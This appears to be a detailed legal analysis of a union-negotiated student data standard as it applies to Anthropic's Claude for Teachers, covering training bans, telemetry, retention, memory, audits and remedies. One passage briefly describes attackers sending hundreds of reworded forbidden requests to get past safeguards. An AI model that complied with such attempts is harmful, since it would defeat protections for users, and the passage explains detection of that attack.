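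Evaluating Claude on the essay is easier to defend. Suppose Anthropic gives the essay to a new version of Claude to check whether it suggests contacting the school counsellor. The test doesn't change any weights, and the exception allows a company to evaluate a specific safeguard. But Anthropic could not use the same test to decide which version writes the best lesson plans.

### Telemetry Data

The rules are looser for technical records. Suppose the teacher's upload fails, and Anthropic's server logs the time, the file type, the error code, her account number and her district. The log is Covered Data while it contains her account number. If Anthropic removes the number, and nothing left in the log could reasonably identify her or a student, the log becomes Telemetry Data and the main training ban no longer applies to it.

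Removing the teacher's name and account number from a log is not always enough to make it Telemetry Data, which can include only technical and operational data. Error messages often quote the text that caused the problem, so the log might contain "row 14: Whitlock, Dana, 61, dyslexia support". If Anthropic deleted that name, the remaining "row 14: 61, dyslexia support" would still be part of the teacher's file.

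The Standard lets a company keep a district's name with telemetry for certain purposes. If a small district has only one fifth-grade teacher, its name and the time of the upload may be enough to identify her. The log would then still be Covered Data, although the same log from New York City might not be.

A company may link telemetry to a district for "product improvements", among other purposes, and that term could describe nearly anything a software company does. The main limit is a list of prohibited uses, which applies whether or not the data includes a district's name. The company may not use telemetry "directly or indirectly" for generative-model training, advertising, student profiling or inferences about people's behaviour.

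The list does not mention training non-generative models, which produce outputs such as a number or a choice instead of text. Anthropic could apparently train such models on Telemetry Data to predict how many teachers will log in at 4 p.m., predict which uploads will fail, or decide which version of Claude should answer a request. Principle 1 bans training "any AI model" on Covered Data, but Telemetry Data is not Covered Data.

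The word "generative" matters here. In 2024, *Clio* described Anthropic's policy as not training its "generative models" on user conversations by default. Anthropic's K-12 Terms, written two years later, bar it from training "models" of any kind on what customers submit. The Standard's drafters could have used the same broad word for telemetry, but they chose the narrower one.

Training non-generative models on purely technical records is probably allowed. A union lawyer could object that the error log started as Covered Data and that removing identifiers is "not a loophole", but directly under that rule, the drafters added that companies may use de-identified data as Telemetry Data. Without this permission, the Telemetry Data category would be nearly useless. In most cases such training should not worry schools, since a forecast of server traffic contains nothing about a child's reading.

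Companies often train a model to score answers, then use the scores to train the model that writes them. Anthropic could build such a scorer from telemetry on how often teachers ask Claude to try again. The scorer would not be generative, but using it to train Claude would indirectly use that telemetry to train a generative model, which the Standard prohibits.

The meaning of "indirectly" is less clear when engineers only learn something from a log. Suppose they learn from the logs that uploads often fail when a spreadsheet contains merged cells. Anthropic can fix the upload software, which is an ordinary product improvement. It could also invent spreadsheets with merged cells and train Claude to read them. The training text would contain no school data, but the engineers would have used the telemetry to decide what to put in it.

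The ban on indirect use, read literally, includes this. Anthropic could answer that it had used the telemetry to find a fault, not to train a model. The invented spreadsheets would not expose anyone's information, and an auditor would struggle to trace where the idea came from. A dispute seems unlikely unless the logs revealed something more sensitive than a problem with merged cells.

### What the agreement adds to Anthropic's own terms

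Anthropic's K-12 Terms address training in one sentence: "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Customer Content means inputs and outputs. The sentence was still in Anthropic's terms at the end of November, after the company had signed the Standard. The agreement therefore gives the school a second, but no stronger, promise not to train on a roster in the exact form the teacher uploaded.

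The agreement adds more to the K-12 Terms when a company alters the data or uses it for something close to training. They do not mention benchmarks, synthetic data or telemetry. The DPA also excludes de-identified data from its definition of Student Data, so its student protections stop applying once nobody could reasonably link the data to a particular person.

This exclusion does not clearly allow Anthropic to train on a roster without names. The K-12 Terms ban training on Customer Content, whether or not it is Student Data, and a teacher's spreadsheet is still her submission after someone deletes the names. Anthropic could argue, however, that the edited file is a new one.

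A less prominent clause in the K-12 Terms makes that argument harder to make. It treats all Customer Content as the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic may use only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the terms. The terms do not oblige Anthropic to make an anonymous training file from a teacher's roster, and they do not clearly give it a right to do so. Anthropic also tells business customers that it may anonymise their data for research or statistics if their contract permits this, but the K-12 Terms contain no such permission.

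The confidentiality clause protects lesson plans as well as pupils' records, and it survives the end of the contract. The list of surviving clauses does not include the clause containing the training ban, but the ban may survive anyway because the terms preserve any provision that has to continue in order to serve its purpose. Schools therefore had good arguments on most of these points before November, and the Standard now gives them an explicit rule to rely on.

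The table compares the two sets of terms for a school that has both. The entries for the Standard on safety classifiers and on what happens after the contract ends come from the text Microsoft signed.

| May Anthropic do this? | K-12 Terms and DPA | The Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Train Claude on the roster as uploaded | No | No |
| Train Claude on a conversation the teacher rated | Unclear | No |
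| Test a new model on the roster | Probably not | No |
| Train Claude on a copy without names | Probably not | No |
| Make synthetic training data from the roster | Probably not | No |
| Train a safety classifier on the flagged essay | No, on the plain wording | Yes, under the exception's conditions |
| Train Claude on an error log that qualifies as Telemetry Data | No explicit rule | No |
| Train Claude on the roster after the contract ends | Probably not | No |

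The DPA is stricter than the Standard in two smaller ways. In the DPA, Anthropic promises not to try to re-identify de-identified data, which the Standard's definition of Telemetry Data does not require. The DPA also allows personal data to be used for debugging only to repair "existing intended functionality", which is much narrower than the "product improvements" for which a company may use telemetry under the Standard.

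The more important difference concerns safety classifiers. The K-12 Terms ban training and contain no written exception for safety, and a classifier is a model. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, which covers personal accounts, mentions training safety models on flagged conversations, but the equivalent page for business customers does not. As worded, the terms Anthropic wrote in July are stricter on this point than the agreement the unions negotiated.

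Signing the Standard doesn't weaken the stricter ban, because under the Microsoft-signed text a company may not use the Standard to reduce any greater protection in a school's own contract. The DPA doesn't override the ban either, although it allows Anthropic to process personal data for the "security, and integrity" of its services and prevails over the K-12 Terms if they conflict. Anthropic can scan messages for danger without training a classifier on them, so the two documents do not conflict.

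A district could lose this advantage when it asks for the Standard's protections. If its new agreement replaced the one-sentence ban with Principle 1, the agreement would also include that principle's safety exception. Some districts may want the exception, because a better classifier could help protect their pupils. A district that doesn't want it should keep Anthropic's original sentence, add the Standard's protections, and state that the stricter rule applies wherever the two differ.

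## What Anthropic may collect, how long it may keep it, and who can delete it

Other parts of the Standard, not its ban on training, limit how many pupils' records Anthropic collects and how long it stores them. A school can set its own retention period. Anthropic has 180 days to clear deleted data from its active systems, and possibly another 180 days to clear it from backups. It normally clears deleted chats within 30 days, but it keeps a chat indefinitely if nobody deletes it or sets a time limit.

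The rules on collection, retention and deletion are in Principles 2, 3 and 10 of the National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Microsoft. The Academy's agreement with Anthropic has the same definitions, so Anthropic's duties are probably the same as Microsoft's unless its addenda contain exceptions.

### What counts as necessary

Under Principle 2, a company may collect, process or store only what is "strictly necessary" to deliver the product the school has contracted for. That can include a pupil's class, assigned teacher, device type or rough location, but only if the product needs them. For example, using Claude to sort 26 pupils into reading groups requires their scores and some label for each child, but not their home addresses.

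A teacher may still send more than Claude needs. If her spreadsheet has a column for disciplinary history, Anthropic can't know the column is irrelevant until it has received the file, so it would be odd to treat every such upload as a breach by the company. The test makes more sense as a limit on what the company asks for or gathers by itself. Anthropic's DPA lets customers choose what to submit, and its list of what they might submit includes discipline records and special education data. Neither document stops a teacher from oversharing, so she should delete the extra columns before uploading the file.

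### Practices that need written approval

Principle 2 also prohibits some practices outright unless the school approves them in writing:

- precise or continuous location tracking, unless the parties have documented a safety or operational need
- behavioural tracking, keystroke logging and constant monitoring of attention
- long-term profiling of students or educators
- collecting biometric data, such as voice prints, facial recognition, gaze tracking or inferences about emotions

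Most of these have little to do with Claude for Teachers, which works mainly with typed text and uploaded files. Lesson recordings are a possible exception, since one of Anthropic's tutorials suggested having Claude review them. A voice print is a set of measurements that lets a computer recognise a speaker, and a recording alone is not one. Transcribing a lesson is therefore probably allowed, but a feature that labelled each pupil by voice would need the district's approval. Anthropic also uses age assurance services to keep people under 18 off Claude. If one of these estimated a teacher's age from her face, it would probably need approval too.

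There are good reasons to let schools make exceptions. For example, a pupil who can't use a keyboard might select words by looking at them, which requires gaze tracking. But the customer, usually the district, approves exceptions, and the prohibitions protect teachers as well as pupils. A district could approve long-term profiling of its own teachers without asking them, even though it employs them and might want to see the results. The Standard doesn't specify who has to sign for the school, or whether ticking a box in an administrator's settings counts as written approval. A local union's labour contract could require the district to get the union's consent before approving an exception.

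The same list includes the parental consent that COPPA requires for children under 13. A school can't waive that requirement by letter, because federal law imposes it. The company must also give schools a way to record which of these children have consent. Little of this affects Claude for Teachers, because Anthropic states in the DPA that it doesn't collect data directly from students. Anthropic's ban on users under 18 is much stricter than anything in the Standard.

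Anthropic must complete a privacy impact assessment before activating a material new feature. The assessment examines how the feature uses data and what could go wrong. A change is material if it is reasonably likely to increase the risk to students' privacy or safety, such as by collecting a new kind of data, keeping data much longer or letting software act for a user. Anthropic would need an assessment, for example, before letting Claude listen to lessons live.

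The company carries out the assessment under its own "standard practices" and initially decides whether a change is material. A school can ask for the relevant documents, but the company may attach confidentiality terms that could prevent the school from showing them to parents. Principle 9 probably gives schools more practical protection, because it requires notice of such features and lets administrators turn them off.

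### Who owns the data

Principle 3 gives the school and its students exclusive ownership of all Covered Data, including Claude's replies. Under Anthropic's K-12 Terms, customers similarly keep their rights to what they submit and own Claude's replies, but only "as between the parties", meaning Anthropic and its customer. The Standard has no such limit, and it doesn't name teachers among the owners.

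The clause is awkward in a contract that a teachers' union negotiated, because Covered Data includes lesson plans. If a teacher uploads a unit on fractions that she developed over several summers, the clause, read literally, makes it the district's property. The drafters presumably only wanted to keep Anthropic from claiming the unit, and a contract between the Academy and Anthropic can't transfer a teacher's copyright to her employer. But if a district copies the sentence into its own agreement, its lawyers could cite that sentence in a later dispute over who owns the unit. Adding "as between the school and Anthropic" would fix the problem.

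### What the company may do with it

Under Principle 2 of the Standard, the company may not use Covered Data for product development, research or anything else beyond the service the school contracted for, unless the school approves in writing. Principle 3 bans using the data for advertising, even with the school's written approval. This is stricter than the DPA, which allows targeted advertising and student profiles if the customer directs them and they fit the purposes the DPA lists.

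Principle 3 also forbids Anthropic to sell, license, share or transfer Covered Data, except to provide the service, comply with the law or "ensure the safety of minors". The first exception covers transfers to subprocessors, such as a company that rents servers to Anthropic.

The exception for minors' safety has no further conditions. If a pupil's essay suggested abuse at home, Anthropic could apparently send it to the authorities without telling the school. Many people would want it to, but a mistaken report can seriously harm a family, and the teacher may know something the essay leaves out. A district could ask Anthropic to contact the school first unless the delay would put the child at risk.

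In 2025, Weingarten feared that teachers' data might end up with the federal government's cost-cutting office. Under the legal exception, the Standard would not stop Anthropic from complying with a valid legal demand for such data. However, Anthropic's K-12 Terms require it to notify the customer promptly of a demand, unless the law forbids this, and to cooperate if the customer tries to block or narrow it. A district would need that notice to fight a demand in court.

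### How long a deletion can take

Modan reported in November that schools control how long Anthropic keeps data and when the data is deleted. Under Principle 3, the company must give administrators tools to set their own retention policies and start deletions. It then has 180 days to permanently remove the data from its active systems. It must also purge backups in cycles of no more than 180 days.

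If a district asked Anthropic to delete the reading roster on 15 January 2027, Anthropic would have to remove it from active systems by 14 July 2027. The deadline for backups depends on when their 180 days begin, which the text does not specify. If both periods start with the request, Anthropic would have to delete the backups by 14 July too. If the backup period starts only after Anthropic deletes the active copy, a backup could remain until 10 January 2028, almost a year after the request.

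The longer period fits the way many backups work. A company that copies its systems every night would copy the roster again on the night before it deleted the active version, and a 180-day cycle for that backup would run into January. Principle 10 supports the shorter period because it refers to a single "maximum retention period", and so does the Standard's guiding principle, which is to protect students when in doubt. A district could avoid the dispute by setting one final deletion date for all copies in its agreement. Either limit is long for a class roster, since a hacker could steal the file before it is deleted.

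The company may also make a backup "commercially unrecoverable" instead of deleting it. The Standard doesn't define this phrase, which presumably includes destroying the only key to an encrypted backup. That leaves the file in place but unreadable in practice.

Anthropic may keep some data past these deadlines if a law requires it, if the data is under a legal hold (an instruction to preserve evidence for a dispute), or for as long as reasonably necessary for safety and security work. The school's own retention policy also takes priority. If a district keeps all staff chats for three years, a teacher who wants to delete the roster sooner can't override that policy.

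Public bodies often have to keep records, so a district may have good reason to retain data for a long time, but doing so can also expose teachers. In its Public Sector Addendum, Anthropic accepts that public disclosure laws may require a district to release confidential information, which includes what teachers type into Claude. Privacy law should keep most pupils' records out of such a release, but it may not protect a teacher's candid draft about the curriculum.

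If the school asks, Anthropic must confirm in writing that a deletion is complete. Its duty to delete data at the school's direction lasts until two years after the contract ends or until Anthropic no longer holds any Covered Data, whichever is later.

Parents can't start a deletion themselves. Under the DPA, Anthropic forwards a parent's request to the school, which decides what to do. If the school needs help with the request, Anthropic generally has 45 days to respond.

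### Where Anthropic's own terms are faster

When a school leaves, the DPA requires Anthropic to delete all copies of its data within 30 days, including backups and copies that subprocessors hold. A district whose agreement ended on 30 June 2027 could expect deletion by 30 July. The Standard's limits alone might let Anthropic keep copies into 2028, but the earlier date would apply because a company may not use the Standard to reduce stronger protection in a school's contract.

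The DPA has three exceptions to the 30-day limit. Anthropic may keep data that the law requires it to store, that it needs to resolve a dispute with the customer, or that it needs "to combat harmful use of the Services". On its help page for teachers, Anthropic mentions only the legal exception. The harmful-use exception is the broadest, since the DPA neither defines "harmful use" nor sets a time limit. The Standard's safety exception has no fixed time limit either, but it requires the company to prove that it needed the data.

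Anthropic's terms are less precise about deletions during the contract. The DPA requires Anthropic to delete personal data, or provide tools for doing so, "within a reasonable time period". The K-12 Terms require it to destroy a customer's confidential information "promptly upon request", except for backups and anything it must keep by law. That clause has no exception for chats flagged by safety software, so a district could argue that Anthropic must destroy those too. Anthropic would probably reply that its service-specific terms, which are also part of the contract, let it keep what customers send to certain models.

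Anthropic states on a help page that a deleted chat disappears from the user's history immediately and from Anthropic's back-end storage within 30 days. The K-12 Terms don't list help pages among the contract documents, so Anthropic could probably lengthen this period without the customer's agreement. The Standard's limit is binding but allows 180 days, so a district that wants a binding 30-day limit should write one into its agreement.

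Anthropic keeps rated conversations for five years, and nothing in the Standard exempts them from deletion. If the fifth-grade teacher presses thumbs-down in the conversation about her reading groups and the district later asks for the roster to be deleted, Anthropic should delete the rated copy too. But it stores that copy without the user's and customer's IDs, so it may struggle to find the right conversation.

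| | The Standard | Anthropic's K-12 Terms and DPA | Anthropic's help pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The school deletes a chat | 180 days, plus backup cycles of up to 180 days | "Promptly", or within a "reasonable" time | 30 days |
| The school's agreement with Anthropic ends | The same limits, after the school has had time to export | 30 days, with three exceptions | 30 days |
| Safety software flags a chat | As long as reasonably necessary | No fixed limit | Up to 2 years for the text and 7 years for the software's scores |
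| A teacher rates a reply | No special period | No special period | 5 years |

### What happens if nobody deletes anything

Individual teachers, who are on the Team plan, have to delete their chats by hand. According to Anthropic's *Can you delete data that I sent via Team and Enterprise plans?*, only Enterprise customers can set their own retention periods. If a teacher forgets about a roster she uploaded in September, it will still be in her account the following summer.

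The districts' Enterprise plan also keeps data indefinitely until an account owner changes the setting. The shortest period an owner can choose is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. The period restarts whenever somebody opens the chat. If the district chose 30 days and the teacher opened her reading-groups chat every two weeks until 25 June, the roster would stay until after 25 July, no matter when she uploaded it.

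The setting can also miss data that an administrator would expect it to delete. Claude lets users group related chats and files in a "project", and chats in a project follow the project's retention period, which has no limit by default. A district that set a 30-day limit for chats but overlooked projects would never automatically delete a roster stored in a project. According to Anthropic, the setting also doesn't apply to some features that run Claude Code in the cloud or to the standalone version of Claude Design. Districts get both Claude Code and Claude Design with their free accounts.

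These gaps may matter once a district has the Standard's protections, because Principle 3 requires "direct control" over retention through administrative tools. Anthropic could point to other ways administrators can delete the data, such as the tool that lets a district's main owner delete any member's chats and files. That would satisfy the right to delete, but it is a poor substitute for an automatic time limit.

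It is also unclear whether a school can choose a retention period shorter than the 30-day minimum. Principle 10 requires the company to follow the retention setting "selected" by the school, which could mean any period the school wants or any period the product offers. The National Academy for AI Instruction may want less than 30 days. In its agreement with Microsoft, it states that it intends to have prompts and replies deleted at the end of each session, unless it chooses a longer period for an educational purpose. Anthropic's ordinary Enterprise settings don't allow deletion that early.

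### What Claude remembers between chats

The Standard defines "Memory Files" as anything a product saves about a user between sessions, such as facts, preferences or summaries of past conversations. These files are Covered Data. Users must be able to see their files, permanently delete them and use the product with memory turned off. The company may use a user's files only to serve that user.

The rights to read and delete saved data work well for students with their own accounts, but less well for pupils whose data is in a teacher's account. If Claude saved a note that a pupil struggles with long words, the teacher could read and delete it, but the pupil or her parents would have to ask the school to do so.

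Memory is off by default on Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An owner can turn it on for the organisation, and each member can then read, edit or delete individual entries in their own memory, pause the feature or erase everything. Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health unless the organisation allows it and the user agrees. Anthropic gives "your health" as an example, so it is unclear whether this rule also stops Claude from saving a pupil's dyslexia in the memory for a teacher's account.

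The main weakness is that deleting a chat doesn't delete the memory entries Claude made from it. The teacher could delete her roster and still have a note about Dana. Principle 2 requires schools to turn off any memory feature not covered by their retention and deletion policies or by equally protective controls. Anthropic states that chat retention policies apply to memory, which is hard to reconcile with entries that remain after a chat expires. A district would do best to leave memory off until Anthropic explains when the entries expire. If memory is already on, turning it off deletes everyone's entries immediately.

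Public districts may not be able to turn memory on, because Anthropic doesn't offer it to organisations with "public-sector" agreements. A public district accepts the Public Sector Addendum when it signs up, but it is uncertain whether that addendum counts as such an agreement. Some Enterprise accounts may also still have an older version of memory, in which the organisation-wide setting is on by default, so administrators should check the setting themselves.

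Even without memory, Claude can search a user's past chats when asked, and this search feature is on by default. "Incognito" chats stay out of both search and memory, but on a district account Anthropic keeps them for at least 30 days, and owners can export them.

### Zero data retention

The Standard allows zero data retention, which would leave little to delete, but doesn't require it. With zero retention, the customer would have to keep any records it needs, and the teacher couldn't reopen her reading groups later.

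Anthropic doesn't offer zero retention for the way most teachers use Claude. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, chat and Cowork on Enterprise plans use standard retention. Zero retention is available for some uses of Claude Code and for software that connects to Claude directly.

Even there, Anthropic has restricted it since 9 June 2026. It now keeps prompts and replies for 30 days when customers use its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, though it has exempted some organisations. It does this to detect attacks that become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of reviewers can see content in certain cases, such as when software flags it,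 and a log they can't alter records each time they do.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a possible compromise in September, in which the data would stay in cloud storage that the customer controls while Anthropic could still check for misuse. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn and to support it on Claude Enterprise. It is uncertain whether free school accounts will qualify. A large district with its own cloud engineers might benefit, but a small one could easily store the data less securely than Anthropic would.

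### Where the data is and how a school can take it away

Under Principle 3, a company must keep Covered Data in the European Union or North America, and the school must be able to find out which region holds its data. Neither the main text of Anthropic's DPA nor its description of the processing specifies a region, so this requirement is a clear gain for schools.

The rule limits where a company may "maintain" data. A company could argue that this covers only storage, and that a server elsewhere may briefly process a roster to produce a reply. The checklist that the National Academy for AI Instruction must complete before using a product refers to data "stored and processed" in the two regions, which supports reading the rule to cover processing too. A district can remove the ambiguity by specifying both storage and processing in its own agreement.

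Schools may also export their data at any time, free of charge, in common formats such as CSV. The company must identify any kinds of data it leaves out of an export and justify the omission. It may not impose technical or contractual barriers that make switching to a competitor much harder. Anthropic already has an export function in its account settings, and it tells teachers who are moving into a district account to download their work first because some of it can't be transferred.

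After the Standard ends, the school must have at least 30 days to export its data before the company deletes it. The DPA requires Anthropic to delete the data within 30 days after the customer's agreement ends. If the Standard and the customer's agreement ended on the same day, Anthropic could meet both requirements only by deleting everything on the thirtieth day. A district that plans to leave should therefore export its data before it gives notice.

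## How a breach would be found and what a school could do

The AFT calls the agreement enforceable, and the Academy can hold Anthropic to it, as can a district that has the terms in its own contract. Finding a violation would be much harder, because a school can see almost nothing of what goes into Claude's training. A district that uses Claude for Teachers for free could probably recover no more than $100 in damages, though it could also ask a court to order Anthropic to stop.

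The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Anthropic confirms the Academy's right to remove Anthropic if the company commits a serious breach and does not fix it. The detailed rules on records, audits and remedies come from the Academy's agreement with Microsoft.

### The annual statement and the records behind it

The most direct check on the training ban is a yearly statement from a senior officer, confirming in plain language that the company did not train on Covered Data in the previous twelve months, apart from the safety exception. The company has to provide the statement only "upon request" from the Academy, but the Academy's own yearly checklist includes reviewing it, so the Academy should be asking every year. Districts have no right to a copy unless they add that right to their own agreements.

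The officer's statement covers less than the ban. Principle 1 also prohibits benchmarking models on school data, but the officer only has to confirm that none of the data went into "training", and the definition of that word does not mention tests. An officer could perhaps sign in good faith after engineers had used class rosters to compare two versions of Claude.

No officer can personally check every training run at a company of Anthropic's size. The signature still has some value, because it gives a senior person a reason to question the engineers before signing. A false statement would also put Anthropic in a worse legal position than a broken promise would. Many states won't let a company cap its liability for fraud, and a regulator can treat a false assurance as deception.

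The National Academy for AI Instruction can test the statement against the company's access logs. Under the Academy's agreement with Microsoft, the company must log all access to Covered Data, including the time, the user and what the user did, and must let the Academy search the logs. An entry might show that an engineer copied a district's rosters to a training server.

But the officer's statement covers a full year, and the company only has to keep the logs for 180 days. In mid-July, it could delete an entry from 15 January. If the Academy received the statement in December and doubted it, the evidence for the first half of the year might already be gone. A district could close this gap in its own agreement by requiring Anthropic to keep the logs for two years.

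### Certificates and audits

The Standard's "Third-Party Audits" section mainly requires certificates. For a SOC 2 Type II report, an independent auditor tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 covers information security management, ISO 27701 covers privacy management, and ISO 42001 covers AI management. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had ISO 42001 certification, which Microsoft still lacked when it signed.

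These auditors examine procedures and samples of records. One might check that engineers need approval to open customer data, then look at 25 of the approvals. Such checks make secret misuse harder, because somebody would have to get around a control that an auditor may test. But the auditors don't search the training text for a district's rosters. A company could also pass every audit while its lawyers read the safety exception too broadly, which is a more likely cause of a breach than an engineer stealing files.

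Under the Standard, the Academy can get existing audit reports, a summary of each year's security tests and the records of processing under the safety exception. It has no general right to send its own auditor into the systems where the company trains its models. These powers are weaker than Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested when he defended the Standard as having "teeth", including audit provisions, as Sparks reported.

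Anthropic's DPA goes further by letting a customer, or an outside auditor the customer chooses, examine Anthropic's controls and its compliance with the DPA. The customer can normally do this once a year, or sooner if there are signs that Anthropic is not complying. The two sides must first agree on the scope, dates and confidentiality rules, which gives Anthropic a good deal of influence over what the auditor sees.

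The audit right also has a gap on training, because it covers compliance with the DPA, while the explicit training ban is in the K-12 Terms. An auditor could still check for training on pupils' records, since the DPA limits what Anthropic may do with personal information. The auditor would have weaker grounds to check for training on a lesson plan with no names in it.

Cost will stop most districts from commissioning an audit. A district pays its own auditor, and it also pays Anthropic's reasonable expenses unless the law requires the audit or the audit follows a security breach. Several districts could appoint the same auditor and split the bill, and the DPA does not prevent the AFT from helping to pay. A district may use the results only to confirm compliance or meet its own regulatory duties, so it should settle in advance whether it may show them to an arbitrator or to parents.

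### Whether an outsider could tell from the model

A school could also try to detect training on student data by testing Claude. A model tends to assign higher probabilities to text it has trained on, and researchers have tried to use this to work out whether a particular text was in the training data, a technique called membership inference.

Membership inference, which tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, doesn't work well enough to prove a case. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested one of the strongest known methods on models with up to a billion weights. They could train many comparison models, some with a given text and some without it, which no school could do. Even so, the method scored below 0.7 in practical settings, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing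 and 1 is perfect. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the method would pick the wrong one more than 30% of the time. For many individual texts, the result depended so much on chance in training that it was no better than a coin flip.

Claude is much larger than these models, and larger models tend to memorise more, so the figures may not apply to it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that would remain even with a better score. If Claude predicts a district's roster very well, it may have trained on that roster, or it may have trained on thousands of similar tables from public websites. To rule out the second explanation, the district would need to know how well Claude would predict the roster without having trained on it, and that would require retraining the model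 without the roster.

Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of proof that a model was trained on a text. One is to get the model to reproduce the text, which is convincing but works only if the model has memorised it. The other is to plant a random marker, called a canary, in the data. For example, a district could add an invented pupil with a random ten-digit number to its rosters. If Claude later assigned that number a higher probability than each of 999 others the district could equally well have drawn, the chance of that happening by coincidence would be one in 1,000.

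A related method works for longer documents. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) reworded the same material several ways, released one version and kept the others private. A model trained on the released version should assign it a higher probability than the private ones. The method detected four sets of test questions that appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001% of it. A union could mark a shared collection of lesson plans in much the same way.

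Both methods need preparation, because a district has to mark a roster before a teacher uploads it. They also need the model's probabilities, which Claude's chat window doesn't show, so the district would probably need Anthropic's cooperation or an order from a judge or arbitrator. If Anthropic removed names and numbers before training, it would remove the canary too, even though training on the rest of the roster would still breach the Standard.

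Sparks observed that teachers often have no way of knowing whether their uploads trained a model, and this is therefore still true under the Standard. If Anthropic broke the ban, the news would most likely come from the company, an employee or documents in a lawsuit.

### When Anthropic must report a data breach

Anthropic would have to tell schools about a hack within two days under the DPA and within three days under the Standard, though the Standard's three days can start earlier.

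| | The Standard | Anthropic's DPA |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 72 hours | 48 hours |
| Start of the clock | The company learns of a confirmed or reasonably suspected breach | Anthropic learns of a breach |
| Data | Covered Data, including lesson plans | Personal information |
| Events | Unauthorised access, disclosure, alteration or destruction | Similar events, if they result from a breach of Anthropic's security |

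Suppose Anthropic's staff see good evidence of a break-in at 9 a.m. on Monday but confirm it only at 3 p.m. on Wednesday. The Standard requires notice by 9 a.m. on Thursday, 72 hours after the first evidence. Under the DPA, Anthropic could argue that it had until 3 p.m. on Friday, 48 hours after confirmation. If the staff were certain on Monday morning, the DPA's deadline would come first, on Wednesday. A district with both documents can insist on the earlier deadline. Both deadlines are shorter than the one in New York's regulations, which give school vendors up to seven days.

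Neither definition mentions training. A district could argue that engineers who take rosters for a training run have gained "unauthorized access". Anthropic could reply that those engineers were allowed to open the files and only misused them, in which case the deadlines would not apply. A separate clause in Anthropic's DPA requires it to tell customers promptly if it decides it can no longer meet its data obligations, but that clause is poorly suited to a training run that has already finished. A district could solve the problem by adding "use for training" to the definition of a breach in its own agreement.

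### What the Academy can do

Under the National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Microsoft, the two sides ordinarily begin by discussing how to fix an alleged breach by the company. The company then gets a "reasonable" time to fix it, with no fixed number of days. The Academy may not remove the company just because the work is unfinished, as long as the company is working diligently on it. If they disagree about whether a breach occurred or how long the repair should take, senior representatives must consult before any removal.

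The repair period suits a missing certificate or a late report. It fits training on student data poorly, because a company can't remove a roster from a finished model by deleting the file. The repair period applies to a "remediable" breach, so the Academy could argue that training does not qualify. The company could offer to filter pupils' names out of Claude's replies and call the problem fixed. The Academy would have good grounds to refuse, since the ban covers using the data as well as revealing it.

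If talks fail, the Academy or the AFT can revoke the company's participation. The company must then stop advertising that it meets the Standard and note its removal on its public trust page. The Academy and the AFT may announce the removal, but they must normally give the company five business days to comment and may not present a disputed accusation as settled. Revocation could hurt sales to schools but would not by itself stop the training.

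In urgent cases, the Academy or the AFT can skip these steps and ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The text lists "prohibited AI training" among the reasons. The Standard has no arbitration clause and no cap on damages, and the law of New York, the Academy's home state, governs it. The Academy itself would lose almost no money from training on a distant district's rosters, so the injunction is much more useful to it than the right to damages. The AFT also has lawyers, which many districts can't spare, so a district with evidence of a breach would do well to contact the AFT early.

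### A district proves that its rosters were used

Suppose a district with 5,000 pupils uses Claude for Teachers free of charge and has added the Standard to its agreement. A former Anthropic employee gives the district documents showing that its reading rosters were included in Claude's training text, and Anthropic does not dispute them.

Adding the Standard gave the district a contractual claim for this breach. According to Gioino, Smith promised that Microsoft would follow the Standard everywhere. Even if Anthropic does the same, a district that never added the Standard might have to rely on the training ban in the K-12 Terms.

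The UFT's president, Michael Mulgrew, said in the AFT's September announcement that the Standard lets districts "end agreements and seek damages from bad actors". Anthropic's K-12 Terms limit each side's liability to $100 or the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. This district paid nothing, so the limit is $100, or two cents per pupil. Sending every family a letter, at a dollar each, would cost the district $5,000. The terms also exclude indirect losses, so Anthropic could dispute whether it owed anything for the letters.

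The Standard does not clearly lift this cap. It gives the district the remedies "available under its agreement" with the company, and that agreement includes the cap. The same sentence introduces the right to end the contract and seek damages with the words "without limitation", but there the phrase means only that the list of remedies is incomplete, not that damages are unlimited.

State law might lift the cap. The K-12 Terms apply it only as far as the law permits, and California law governs for private schools and individual teachers. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a company cannot limit its damages for wilful injury but may do so for a pure breach of contract. The district's lawyers would therefore look for more than a breach of contract, such as a violation of a student privacy statute or a knowingly false statement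 by an officer. A public district would argue under its own state's law, because Anthropic's Public Sector Addendum replaces California law with that of the customer's state.

A district that paid $60,000 a year would have a limit of $60,000, so the problem is worst for the free accounts Anthropic has been offering. Commercial software contracts often set a separate, higher limit for misuse of data. A district can ask for one when it requests the Standard, though Anthropic has little financial reason to accept more risk on a product it gives away.

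Ending the contract would not put much pressure on Anthropic either, because it earns nothing from the account. Leaving could also weaken the district's case by starting the DPA's 30-day deletion period. So before giving notice, the district should demand in writing that Anthropic preserve the rosters and its training records.

### Arbitration and injunctions

The K-12 Terms require arbitration for most disputes, which means a private arbitrator decides them instead of a judge or jury. The district would have to notify Anthropic and allow 45 days for an informal settlement before bringing its claim to a single arbitrator in San Francisco. The terms also waive class actions, so thousands of schools could not combine their $100 claims in one case. The fees alone would probably exceed what the district could win.

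Public districts may not have to arbitrate, because Anthropic's Public Sector Addendum removes the arbitration clause if the district's state law prohibits it. States differ on this. Where the law allows arbitration, a public district still has to arbitrate in San Francisco, even if it is in Maine or Ohio. The addendum also removes the requirement to bring other lawsuits in California, so a public district could normally ask a court closer to home for an injunction.

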